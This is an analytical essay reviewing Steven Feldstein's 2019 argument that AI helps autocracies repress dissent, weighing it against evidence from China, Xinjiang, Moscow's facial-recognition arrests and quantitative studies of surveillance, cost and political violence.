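# Steven Feldstein's "The Road to Digital Unfreedom": how AI could strengthen autocracies, and what the evidence shows

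## What the article argues

*The Road to Digital Unfreedom* is a January 2019 article in the *Journal of Democracy* by Steven Feldstein, an American scholar of technology and foreign policy. It describes how artificial intelligence helps authoritarian governments control their citizens. Its subject is digital repression, the use of information technology to surveil, intimidate, coerce or harass opponents and so deter challenges to the state.

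Feldstein was a deputy assistant secretary in the US State Department's human rights bureau from 2014 to 2017. When the article came out, he taught public affairs at Boise State University and was a nonresident fellow of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He now directs Carnegie's Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program, according to the institute's *Steve Feldstein* page. In an interview about his later work, *Steven Feldstein on Winning the Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order* (2022), he traced his interest to his time at the State Department. Experts in the early 2010s had celebrated social media as "liberation technologies", and he then watched governments use the same tools against the opposition.

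Feldstein uses "AI" in a practical sense, focusing on the combined effect of large data sets, better machine learning and faster computers rather than on disputed definitions. He does this in the article's opening, which Carnegie republished as *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019). His examples are cameras that check live faces against a database and algorithms that search social media for signs of opposition. He treats AI separately from hacking or biometrics because it ties the other tools together, and because he thought policy makers had yet to take its repressive uses seriously. The argument predates chatbots and does not depend on them.

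### The steps of the argument

*Journal of Democracy em Português* (2019) carried the full article in an authorised translation. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Most non-democratic governments, from one-party states to military dictatorships, stay in power through a mix of coercion and co-optation. Coercion means threatening and intimidating potential rivals. Co-optation means keeping them loyal with money, office or a share of power.
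2. Coercion is expensive and labour-intensive, and it takes more resources as time goes on.
3. Coercion also arms people who may turn on the ruler.
4. AI automates much of the work of watching people. A ruler can therefore run a large surveillance operation with fewer agents, which costs less and leaves fewer armed subordinates to fear.
5. Human agents have limited time and attention, and AI systems reach much further. People who know that such a system is watching have a strong reason to conform, even if nobody uses force.
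6. The threats that most often bring autocrats down now come from the streets and the ballot box, and AI is well suited to dealing with both.

Feldstein concludes that repression through AI requires fewer people, less physical harassment and less money than conventional repression, and may still have a wider effect. He expects other governments to copy the first users once they see it work.

The third step comes from the political scientist Milan Svolik's book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). It is a version of what economists call the principal-agent problem. The ruler (the principal) needs security forces (the agents) to act in the ruler's interest, but whatever enables them to crush the opposition also enables them to act against the regime. A dictator therefore has to worry about a coup as well as the shirking that worries an ordinary employer. In *Dictators Want to Automate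 Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) writes that dictators usually respond by promoting loyal mediocrities over able officers, which leaves a state that governs badly and handles crises even worse.

Gunitsky says AI might help a ruler either monitor subordinates more closely or do without them. Feldstein's 2019 argument relies on the second. The remaining officers and the technicians who run the system must still be loyal, so Feldstein claims only that AI can reduce the problem of disloyalty.

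In a footnote, Feldstein uses the Stasi, East Germany's security service, to illustrate how expensive human surveillance was. Its informants equalled about 1% of the population, and the economic burden was heavy and continuous. The example gives a good sense of how much labour such surveillance can require, but Feldstein gives no comparable headcount for a digital system, which needs equipment, maintenance and police officers to act on what it finds.

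Other scholars have made the same argument about cost. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright wrote in Foreign Affairs (2020) that "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages". This is true of wages but ignores other costs. In a chapter for Ogden and Hagen (2023), *Digital Repression*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor added that a government that once had to recruit, train and arm thousands of loyal cadres can now buy the technology abroad and teach a small staff to use it. Feldstein was a little more guarded in an interview with Gould (2023), *The other AI*. He said the tools can be expensive to develop, but argued that relying wholly on old-fashioned security forces is more expensive and politically riskier.

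Step five describes a chilling effect, in which people censor themselves because they think they may be watched, even though no one uses force. The effect depends on people knowing about the surveillance and believing it works, so even a poor system can silence those who overrate it. Measuring how accurately a system finds dissenters is therefore a poor test of how many people it frightens into silence. If the authorities never act on critical messages, people will presumably learn that detection is harmless, so automated surveillance still needs officers who can make arrests.

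### Why crowds and elections

The sixth step rests on figures for how autocracies end. Between 1946 and 1988, coups were the most common cause, at 48.6% of cases. Between 1989 and 2017 their share fell to 13%, below that of civil wars, and popular revolts and election defeats became the most common causes. The figures up to 2010 come from a data set by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which Feldstein extended to 2017 with Frantz's help.

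Feldstein infers that a ruler who wants to survive should shift resources towards containing popular movements and manipulating elections. A palace guard does little to protect a ruler who loses an election, and sending troops against a crowd carries the costs and risks described in steps two and three. Monitoring software lets the regime act before a crowd forms.

The figures are shares of all exits, so they don't measure the danger of a coup in any given year. Suppose coups ended ten regimes in each of two periods, while everything else ended ten in the first and seventy in the second. The share of coups would drop from 50% to 12.5% with no change in their number. The figures also count only the threats that succeeded. Coups may have become rarer partly because rulers got better at preventing them, in which case a ruler who stopped guarding against them would be making a mistake. These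 limits don't defeat the inference, which requires only the weaker claim that crowds and voters are now the largest source of danger. The figures support that claim.

This step is in some tension with the third. If coups have become a minor reason rulers lose power, protection from disloyal soldiers would seem to be worth less than it was. The likely answer is that mass protests also make rulers depend on soldiers' loyalty. A protest can topple a ruler when he orders troops to fire and they refuse, so a tool that prevents the protest also spares him from having to rely on their obedience. Feldstein comes close to saying this when he notes that rulers would rather avoid the political risk of sending in security forces at all.

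The article illustrates its argument with three scenarios, which are not forecasts. In the first, a one-party regime prevents mass protest. In the second, a government suppresses unrest in a province modelled on Xinjiang, in western China. In the third, an autocrat uses disinformation to win an election.

### China's role and the advice to democracies

Feldstein wrote that China "is driving the proliferation of AI technology to authoritarian and illiberal regimes" and called this a key component of its geopolitical strategy. He opens with examples of Chinese companies selling facial recognition abroad, Yitu to a Malaysian police auxiliary and CloudWalk to the government of Zimbabwe. He argues that Beijing has two motives beyond profit. The first is that other countries threaten China's position less when their methods of government are more like its own. The second is that governments that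 depend on Chinese equipment to control their populations will come under pressure to align with Chinese interests.

Feldstein soon softened this position. In a version for general readers, *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy* (April 2019), he kept the warning about dependence but wrote that "for now" China's main motive appeared to be winning the market and making money. He also named American suppliers, including IBM and Cisco. In his 2023 chapter for Ogden and Hagen, he listed the idea that China is the main driver of digital repression as a common error among policy makers.

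Feldstein thinks democracies are at risk too. He cites the Church Committee, the US Senate inquiry that followed revelations in the 1970s that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights activists and protesters. He thinks established democracies have checks strong enough to lower the risk, and sees far more danger in fragile ones such as Poland, Hungary and the Philippines.

Feldstein therefore advised democracies to counter China's efforts, limit their own use of surveillance technology, and help build international rules through a process that authoritarian governments cannot capture. He suggested the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights as one model for those rules. He also urged democracies to support civil society. Many local groups in repressive countries had moved their work online without adopting even widely available protections such as encryption, and he called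 for them to get money, training and technical help. He wanted civil society groups in democracies to act as watchdogs, and he asked engineers to share responsibility for how others use their systems.

Governments have followed little of this advice consistently. On self-restraint, Ogden and Hagen cite reports that every EU member state had acquired commercial spyware, and they describe how Greece's intelligence service wiretapped an opposition leader. The United States issued an order in 2023 that, as Feldstein described it to Gould, closes the American market to firms selling spyware to abusive regimes. He supported the order but expected those regimes to find something similar elsewhere. Thomas Carothers argues in *America Walks Away from Global Democracy* that the Trump administration has since abandoned earlier pro-democracy policies and taken several pro-autocratic steps. If he is right,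 support for democracy abroad has lost its largest backer.

### How strong the claim is, and how Feldstein revised it

Feldstein argued in 2019 that AI is "accelerating a global resurgence of authoritarianism". He did not claim that AI started the resurgence, which he dated to before digital repression. He cited an estimate from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, that about 2.5 billion people lived in countries affected by this trend towards autocracy. Nor did he claim that AI makes autocracy permanent. A ruler who can spot protest earlier and more cheaply is more likely to stay in power, but can still lose it.

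Feldstein's later comments fit the modest reading. He said that surveillance and censorship had not stopped the protests of late 2022 in Iran and China but had made it harder to mobilise people. He expected the police to use mass surveillance to identify participants afterwards. He also noted that the Chinese authorities had begun to roll back their Covid restrictions under pressure from the protests.

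*Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, a working paper from April 2019, restates the case as three advantages for autocrats: AI helps with the loyalty problem, costs substantially less than traditional surveillance, and is particularly effective against challenges from outside the regime. This version is easier to test because each claim can be wrong independently of the others. A system might save money on informants but require as many police as before, or it might reduce street protests without making the generals any less dangerous. The paper doesn't list the chilling effect separately, although in the original article that effect allows a small apparatus to influence a whole population. It also describes China more mildly, as "a key proliferator".

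*The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), the book that grew out of this research, covers much more than AI. Feldstein did fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, and sorted the methods of digital repression into five groups: surveillance, censorship, disinformation, internet shutdowns, and the targeting of individual users for what they do online. The emphasis moved from the technology to the governments that use it. In an interview with E-International Relations, Feldstein warned against being "overly deterministic" about technology and said the best guide to whether a regime would adopt these techniques was how repressive it already was.

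The Thai state adopted digital repression while still relying on many human helpers and on physical violence. This fits poorly with the idea that digital repression needs few people and little violence. An extract from the book in *Steven Feldstein's "The Rise of Digital Repression"* (2021) describes a government that leaves most citizens alone but cracks down on those it regards as a threat. Royalist groups published the profiles of alleged offenders on Facebook and reported suspects to the police. The government had reportedly trained more than 100,000 students as "cyber scouts" to watch others online. Attackers beat one activist with baseball bats on the evening before a planned rally. The case does not refute the 2019 article, because Thailand was not a prominent example of AI use at the time.

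Reviewers received the book well. Gohdes (2022), in *The Rise of Digital Repression*, a review for *Perspectives on Politics*, called it the "most detailed stocktaking" of the subject to date. Reyhan Topal valued its new indexes of digital repression and AI surveillance. Carnegie's page on the book quotes both to promote it. The book won the 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order. Rød, of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found it engaging but could not see why AI and big data had their own chapter near the end, when governments were already using both. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the 2019 article, which treated AI as a category worth examining separately.

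In *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (September 2026), Feldstein and Joshi name scale, speed and efficiency as AI's three advantages for authoritarian leaders. The three no longer include relief from disloyal security forces, which headed the list in April 2019. They also say that the same tools help activists organise and make corruption much harder to hide.

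## Finding dissenters and heading off protest

Feldstein's first scenario describes a one-party government trying to stop mass protest. The economy is stagnant, and spontaneous demonstrations broke out the year before. The government can't afford mass detentions and fears that an open crackdown would set off a revolt. It chooses preventive repression, which means acting against opponents before they mobilise. Feldstein describes the operation roughly in this order:

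1. Officials search social media and private messages for opposition leaders and influential followers. Where a group uses encryption, they buy spyware from a company such as FinFisher or NSO Group, or hire a cheaper freelance hacker.
2. They build profiles of activists and map their networks.
3. Pattern-recognition software combines this material with other databases and flags people who seem inclined to dissent. It also picks out spreading grievances and messages that suggest a protest is close.
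4. Police arrest selected people before the protest happens.
5. If people gather anyway, officials watch the crowd form. WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, already offered "heat maps" of crowd density. Cameras can also look for political placards and for wanted faces.
6. The government knocks the organisers' sites offline, and bots flood their channels with misleading posts.

Measuring the density of a crowd requires no judgement about anyone's loyalties. Matching a face to a photograph on file is harder, but officers can check the answer. Most of the dispute is about using software to predict what people will do.

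### Evidence from China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports. They also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts for purchases from facial recognition companies. They separated purchases by the police and other security agencies from those by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks.

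The economists first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity usually varies, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both, so they isolated the unrest that came from the weather. When protest was breaking out elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain and similar conditions affected whether it spread to a prefecture that day. Unrest of this kind led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

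It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues say they can't estimate this directly by comparing AI purchases with later unrest. Police buy AI in places that are already restless, and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next. A simple comparison could therefore make AI look useless, or even harmful, when it was reducing unrest.

They looked instead at how prefectures responded to weather that favours unrest. Such weather produced less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras combined cut it by about half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest.

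This is good evidence that the systems help, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the stock of AI, unlike the weather, isn't effectively random, and a local government that invests in police AI may tighten other controls at the same time. The economists ruled out some alternative explanations by showing that AI bought by bodies outside the security agencies had no such effect, and that taking police hiring into account barely changed the result. The second weakness is that the estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version it passes only the loose 10% test of statistical significance, although it passes the usual 5% test once they allow for population. A larger stock of AI made almost no difference in average weather, but it helped when conditions favoured protest, which is when a government would most want it to.

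News reports are an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press. The economists answer that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors are likely to treat differently. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

The study also provides evidence on Feldstein's claim about labour. A year after a police department bought AI, local police hiring was significantly lower, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs rather than patrol.

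An earlier comparison of countries supports this. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* that autocracies using digital repression face a lower risk of protest than those that don't. This is weaker evidence, because governments able to run digital repression may also be better at preventing protest by other means.

*AI-tocracy* studies facial recognition but doesn't observe how the police used the systems. Officers may have identified people after a protest, followed known suspects or frightened people into staying at home. The results therefore support the scenario as a whole better than they support step three.

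### Facial recognition in Moscow

In September 2017 Moscow had live facial recognition on more than 3,000 cameras, according to a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. *Surveillance of the population*, a briefing from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that by 2024 the city had around 230,000 cameras, a third of which fed a recognition system.

At first the police mostly used cameras to find people after a protest. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* summarises a review of more than 2,000 Moscow cases, in which cameras played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most of the detentions came in 2021. Several files mention a facial recognition algorithm, and some describe officials comparing passport photographs with camera images. In others, officers may have matched the pictures by eye. Defendants appealed 153 guilty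 outcomes, and about 90% of them stood.

Arresting protesters later lets the police avoid confronting a crowd. The practice predates the Moscow cameras. *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, counts 219 such detentions in 2018. After the 2020 protests in Khabarovsk, in Russia's far east, police detained 121 people, almost twice as many as at the protests themselves.

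After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the authorities began to intercept people on their way to demonstrations (The Signal, 2023). OVD-Info recorded at least 141 preventive detentions through facial recognition that year, according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*. Of these, 37 took place on Victory Day and 43 on Russia's National Day, when the authorities expected protests.

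One of the people detained was Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee. Masri reports in *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* that police stopped him in a metro station on his way to an anti-war protest. Officers told him the system had flagged him for his activism. Just over a week earlier, he had stood alone in Pushkin Square with a home-made anti-war poster. His detention closely resembles step four of the scenario, but the police did not need an algorithm to predict his views because he had already shown them in public.

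Police have since used the technology on people who are not protesters. In October 2025 Moscow police detained a 19-year-old in the metro who was contesting his draft order in court. They took him to a conscription centre where around 20 other young men in similar circumstances were reportedly being held. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) attributes the account to a rights group representing him. In August 2026 the mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that facial recognition had identified more than 30,000 criminals, according to the state outlet Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. That figure covers crime in general, not political arrests specifically.

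Detentions at rallies in Russia have meanwhile fallen, from 1,244 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026). Longer sentences and the prosecution of activists also discourage people from turning out, so the cameras alone may not explain the drop. Russians in different regions still demonstrated at least twice a month over matters such as construction and hot water, mostly without interference, while the authorities continued to crack down on anti-war rallies and on gatherings in memory of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

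Court rulings have done little to restrain the system. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Moscow's use of facial recognition against a solo protester had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, but Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority in 2022.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can help police confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, but doubt that it can reliably pick unknown opponents out of a whole population.

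Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a predictive system needs a threshold, a score above which it labels a person risky. If the government sets the threshold low, it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against it, while a high threshold spares the innocent but misses real threats. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

The problem is worse when opponents are rare. A false positive is an innocent person whom the system flags, and the base rate is the share of the population who really are opponents. The share of alarms that are correct is:

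correct share = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, s is the share of real opponents the system flags, and f is the share of innocent people it flags.

In their example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99% accuracy. If that means it flags 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces about ten correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, or one innocent person in 100,000.

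The result depends heavily on who is in the group. The same system performs very differently as the base rate rises:

| Real opponents per million people | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true for a fixed error rate, but a better model can reduce false positives and false negatives at the same time. It may not reduce them enough, because a thousandfold cut in false positives would be hard to achieve when predicting political behaviour.

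Skeptics give two reasons to doubt that AI will help governments find dissenters and head off protest. People adapt by using coded language, changing platforms or leaving their phones at home, so the patterns a model has learned go out of date. The data are also poor. Local officials hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance, and frightened citizens conceal what they think. Yang and Roberts argued in 2023 that censored, fearful populations yield poor training data. If discontented people write the same cautious posts as loyal ones, a model trained on those posts would struggle to tell them apart.

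This problem seems worst for systems that analyse speech. It matters less for location records and contact lists, which are harder to falsify, and hardly at all for facial recognition, which doesn't depend on what people are willing to say.

### Health codes and the White Paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian draw their main evidence from China's pandemic controls. The Health Code app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which might determine whether they could travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people received red codes and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings.

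In October 2022 banners criticising the government appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. The next month, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. These White Paper protests avoided forbidden words, which made them harder to suppress. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some participants. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

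The episode shows that arbitrary automated decisions can add to public anger, but it is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma, because the codes were meant to measure the risk of infection, not disloyalty. The Henan case was deliberate abuse, so greater accuracy would not have prevented it. People were also protesting against nearly three years of lockdowns, which would have caused resentment even with perfect codes. The later detentions fit the Russian pattern, in which the police are better at finding people who have already protested than at predicting who will.

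### When false alarms matter less

The objection is weaker when the police begin with a suspect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the difference between recognising a known person and judging an unknown one "not of degree but of kind". Under the formula, it seems to be partly one of degree, because the friends and contacts of known activists will include a much higher share of opponents than the general public does. If one in a hundred of them is a real opponent, half the people flagged by the system in the example will be real opponents. In Feldstein's scenario, the government maps activist networks before it uses software to flag anyone. This approach misses people with no links to the existing opposition, who matter in a spontaneous protest.

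A quick second check also helps. If the system scans a million people once and an officer spends an hour on each of the 10,000 alarms, the checks would take six officers about a year, which most police forces could manage. If the system produced 10,000 new alarms every day, the same checks would need well over a thousand officers. Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that human review can become a bottleneck, but how soon depends on how often the system scans and how many alarms repeat.

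Language models could make the second check much cheaper. A keyword filter flags a banned phrase wherever it appears, but a language model can read the whole conversation and often tell a joke or a news report from a call to protest. If a second test were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and keep nearly all the correct ones. About 9% of the remaining alarms would then be correct. A third such test would raise that share to about 90%.

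It is difficult to make the checks independent, because two models that read the same guarded messages are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Further checks therefore help most when they use different evidence, such as location records or an interview. The Chinese government also appears unwilling to leave political judgements to software alone. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that its rules for generative AI services require human review of politically sensitive functions.

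Wrongly deleting a post usually causes less anger than wrongly jailing its author, so a government can set a lower threshold for censorship than for arrest and let software delete posts on its own. In 2025 Russia went further and tested "white lists" of approved sites that keep working when the authorities cut mobile internet. OVD-Info cites an analysis describing this as a shift from banning unwanted content to banning everything not specifically permitted. A white list requires no prediction, but it blocks a lot of harmless activity. By July, people in 79 regions were reporting mobile outages, some connected with drone attacks.

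Some governments also don't much mind punishing innocent people. Feldstein thought that Xinjiang's policing algorithms probably produced many false positives, but the authorities kept using them. In Moscow, police detained the journalist and activist Yekaterina Maksimova five times in a year because the metro cameras had "reacted" to her. Officers often seemed not to know why and released her after a few hours, according to The Star's *The cyber gulag* (2023). These stops took little effort from the police, and she began to avoid the metro when she had to be on time.

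The government in the first scenario is more cautious. It chose selective arrests because it feared broader repression would start a revolt, so thousands of wrongful arrests would defeat its purpose. The calibration dilemma is therefore a serious objection to the scenario if the government scans everyone and acts on each alarm, but a much weaker one if software only helps officers decide which known activists and associates to investigate.

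### Disinformation in elections

In Feldstein's third scenario, an autocrat has to hold a national election and wants to discredit the opposition. Bots and paid trolls exploit the algorithms that choose what people see on social media to push the government's message to more users. AI identifies influential users whom officials can recruit, and tailors false stories to particular groups or individuals. The government also releases deepfakes, realistic fabricated video or audio in which rivals appear to say or do something disgraceful. Feldstein describes a method in which one AI system produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and the first uses the results to improve.

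False positives matter little here, because a bot that sends propaganda to a loyal voter wastes a message but doesn't create a new opponent. The campaign can therefore work with crude targeting. Its weakness is that people may ignore or disbelieve the messages.

Feldstein's examples don't show that disinformation wins elections for autocrats. He cites Russia's attempt to influence the 2016 American election, a foreign operation, and Saudi trolls' attacks on dissidents such as the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, which were unrelated to an election. The ruler in Feldstein's scenario also tampers with ballot boxes and suppresses votes, so even a clear victory would be poor evidence that the disinformation worked.

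## Whether AI replaces security forces

Feldstein's most distinctive claim is that AI can do work for which autocrats otherwise need large, expensive and possibly disloyal security forces. This is really three claims, and each calls for different evidence:

- Governments need fewer people to watch the population. After adopting AI, they should employ fewer informants and analysts for each person they monitor.
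- They need fewer people to use force. Arrests, beatings and troop deployments should fall because opponents have gone quiet.
- They run less risk that their own forces will turn on them. Rulers should rely less on soldiers and police, and coups and mutinies should become rarer as a result.

Headcounts alone can be misleading, because a government may watch more people when surveillance gets cheaper. It could then hire more staff even if it needs fewer for each person watched.

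### Xinjiang

Feldstein modelled his second scenario on Xinjiang, which has about 21 million inhabitants, many of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic minority. The technical centre of the crackdown there is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a predictive policing system that Human Rights Watch brought to light. It works roughly like this:

1. The platform collects data from security cameras, many with facial recognition, and from "Wi-Fi sniffers" that pick up identifying details from nearby phones and laptops. It adds number plates, the identity cards that police inspect at checks, and health and bank records.
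2. Algorithms search the combined data for patterns that might point to a threat. Outsiders don't know how strong a pattern has to be before the system reacts.
3. When the system flags someone, the security forces may pick that person up and hold them indefinitely.

The authorities also used scanners to copy contacts, messages and photographs from people's phones, and set up a compulsory DNA database for residents aged 12 to 65. Feldstein notes that outsiders did not know how closely the IJOP was connected to the state's other data collection.

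The authorities also used an enormous amount of human labour. They divided communities into a grid and, in some districts, put police posts a few dozen metres apart. Tens of thousands of security personnel staffed these posts. The re-education camps held an estimated one million people or more, about one resident in twenty. Inmates lived in locked rooms under harsh discipline, criticised themselves and repeated political slogans.

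The spending figures are harder to interpret. Xinjiang's reported allocation for security-related investment projects rose from $27 million in 2015 to over $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017 alone. Feldstein calls this a paltry sum compared with what a similar system without AI would have cost, but he doesn't estimate that cost.

A rough calculation doesn't settle whether AI surveillance costs less than a human force. In 1989 the Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees for about 16 million people, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020). The same ratio in Xinjiang would mean about 130,000 staff. If each cost $10,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $1.3 billion a year, not much more than Xinjiang set aside for investment in three months. Equipment lasts for years, which favours Feldstein's argument, and the Stasi could not have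 followed millions of phones and faces. But the investment figures presumably leave out most of the wages of the officers in the police posts. Feldstein may well be right that no human force could match the system's reach at that price, but that doesn't mean the government saved money.

The IJOP probably saves labour in searching records, since it covers far more than officers could read. But it also creates work, because each flag gives the police another person to question or detain, and officers collect some of the data by stopping people and checking their documents. In Xinjiang, AI supplemented a large security force. Feldstein acknowledges that the case mixes old and new methods, but it is hard to reconcile with his general claim that repression through AI needs fewer people and less physical harassment.

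### Police spending in the rest of China

Xinjiang is an extreme case, so evidence from ordinary Chinese counties is useful. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) studied the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance programme that predates modern facial recognition. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

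Xu compared changes in spending between counties that had finished the first phase of the surveillance system and counties that had not. After 2005, the counties that had finished that phase spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security, depending on the statistical method. This spending covers local police, prosecutors and courts, but not most of the cost of the system itself, which the central government paid.

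The spending result depends on knowing which places had finished, which Xu inferred from a list of about 40 police bureaus that the ministry had praised for their work. A praised bureau may belong to a local government that favours the police anyway. This possible bias is less worrying because spending in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2006.

Xu's second test is stronger. A later phase of the project installed camera networks in about 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves. The pilots were spread fairly evenly across the provinces, and earlier political arrests did not predict which places took part. Using a database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found that the cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. By 2017 the gap between pilot and other counties had closed. Xu suggests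 that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

The savings came instead from welfare and agricultural spending, which grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. This shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security. Xu's explanation is that when the government can't tell committed opponents from people who are mildly discontented, it has to keep everyone content with public services, a broad form of co-optation. Once it can find the committed opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

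Digital surveillance may be cheaper, as Feldstein argues, in that it lowers the total cost of staying in power, even while raising the cost of the police. In his 2023 interview with Gould, Feldstein compared the technology with "relying wholly" on old-fashioned security forces. That comparison easily favors the technology, but few governments now face such a choice. A ruler usually decides how much technology to add to an existing force, and Xu's results suggest that adding it gives that force more work.

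*AI-tocracy*, by contrast, found that police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Xu measured spending on police, prosecutors and courts, while Beraja and colleagues measured new police hiring, and a department can hire fewer people while its budget grows. The technology also differed. A database that alerts officers to a petitioner's travel plans gives them a new task, whereas facial recognition can reduce the time they spend patrolling or looking through footage. If that is right, newer systems may save more police labour than older ones did.

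In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that surveillance in China depends above all on the Communist Party's organisation, the police and large numbers of informants, and that technology strengthens a system built on human labour. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, likewise describes a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations. A neighbourhood informant can report a private conversation or a change of mood that leaves no digital trace, which may be why the party still uses informants alongside digital surveillance.

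Replacing human watchers with digital surveillance could help a ruler even where it saves no money. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital and in-person surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to damage people's trust in one another or their view of the government's legitimacy. Students are not typical of the population, though Xu found supporting evidence in a national survey.

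### Whether surveillance reduces violence

If AI replaced force, governments that used more digital repression should become less violent. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, tested this with data on dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. They combined experts' ratings of six practices, including social media monitoring, internet filtering and shutdowns, into a score for each government. When a government's score rose from one year to the next, torture and political killing rose as well. The result held when they left out civil wars and the years in which regimes fell.

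Their explanation is that surveillance helps governments identify whom to attack. In Egypt, the authorities reportedly put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what they learned to choose whom to arrest. By 2019, they had arrested at least 33 opposition figures this way.

The study covers much more than AI, including internet shutdowns, which don't require it. It also measures how violent a government is rather than how many people its security forces employ, and a smaller force could torture more people. The scores come from experts, and an expert who thinks a government has become harsher may raise its scores for both digital repression and violence. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that digital tools let governments give up physical force.

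Frantz and colleagues also found that digital repression lowers the risk of protest. A dictatorship had a 58% chance of facing at least one protest in a given year, and a one-unit rise in the digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered this by about four to six percentage points. The effect on survival was less clear. Regimes with more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7%, but this result disappeared under some other statistical methods. When a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse barely changed. Only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, so the data might well miss a modest benefit.

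Dragu and Lupu (2020) studied this question in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* using game theory, the mathematics of how each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In their model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising. New technology makes both easier, so it isn't obvious who gains.

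When the opposition tries harder to organise, the government has more to lose and represses more. When the government represses more, organising is less likely to succeed, so the opposition tries less. Repression therefore increases when technology makes either organising or repression easier. With more repression, the government stops movements early more often, even though the technology has also helped its opponents.

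Dragu and Lupu infer that there might be fewer mass killings and fewer arrests of protesters, simply because fewer protests would start. They warn against taking this as progress in human rights. Their prediction is compatible with the findings of Frantz and colleagues if surveillance prevents some massacres but makes it easier to find and torture individuals. However, their model can't show that technology saves money, because Dragu and Lupu assume from the start that it does, which Feldstein's critics doubt. They mention agents' pay and the risk of disobedience as costs of repression, but they combine all costs into a single one that falls as technology improves.

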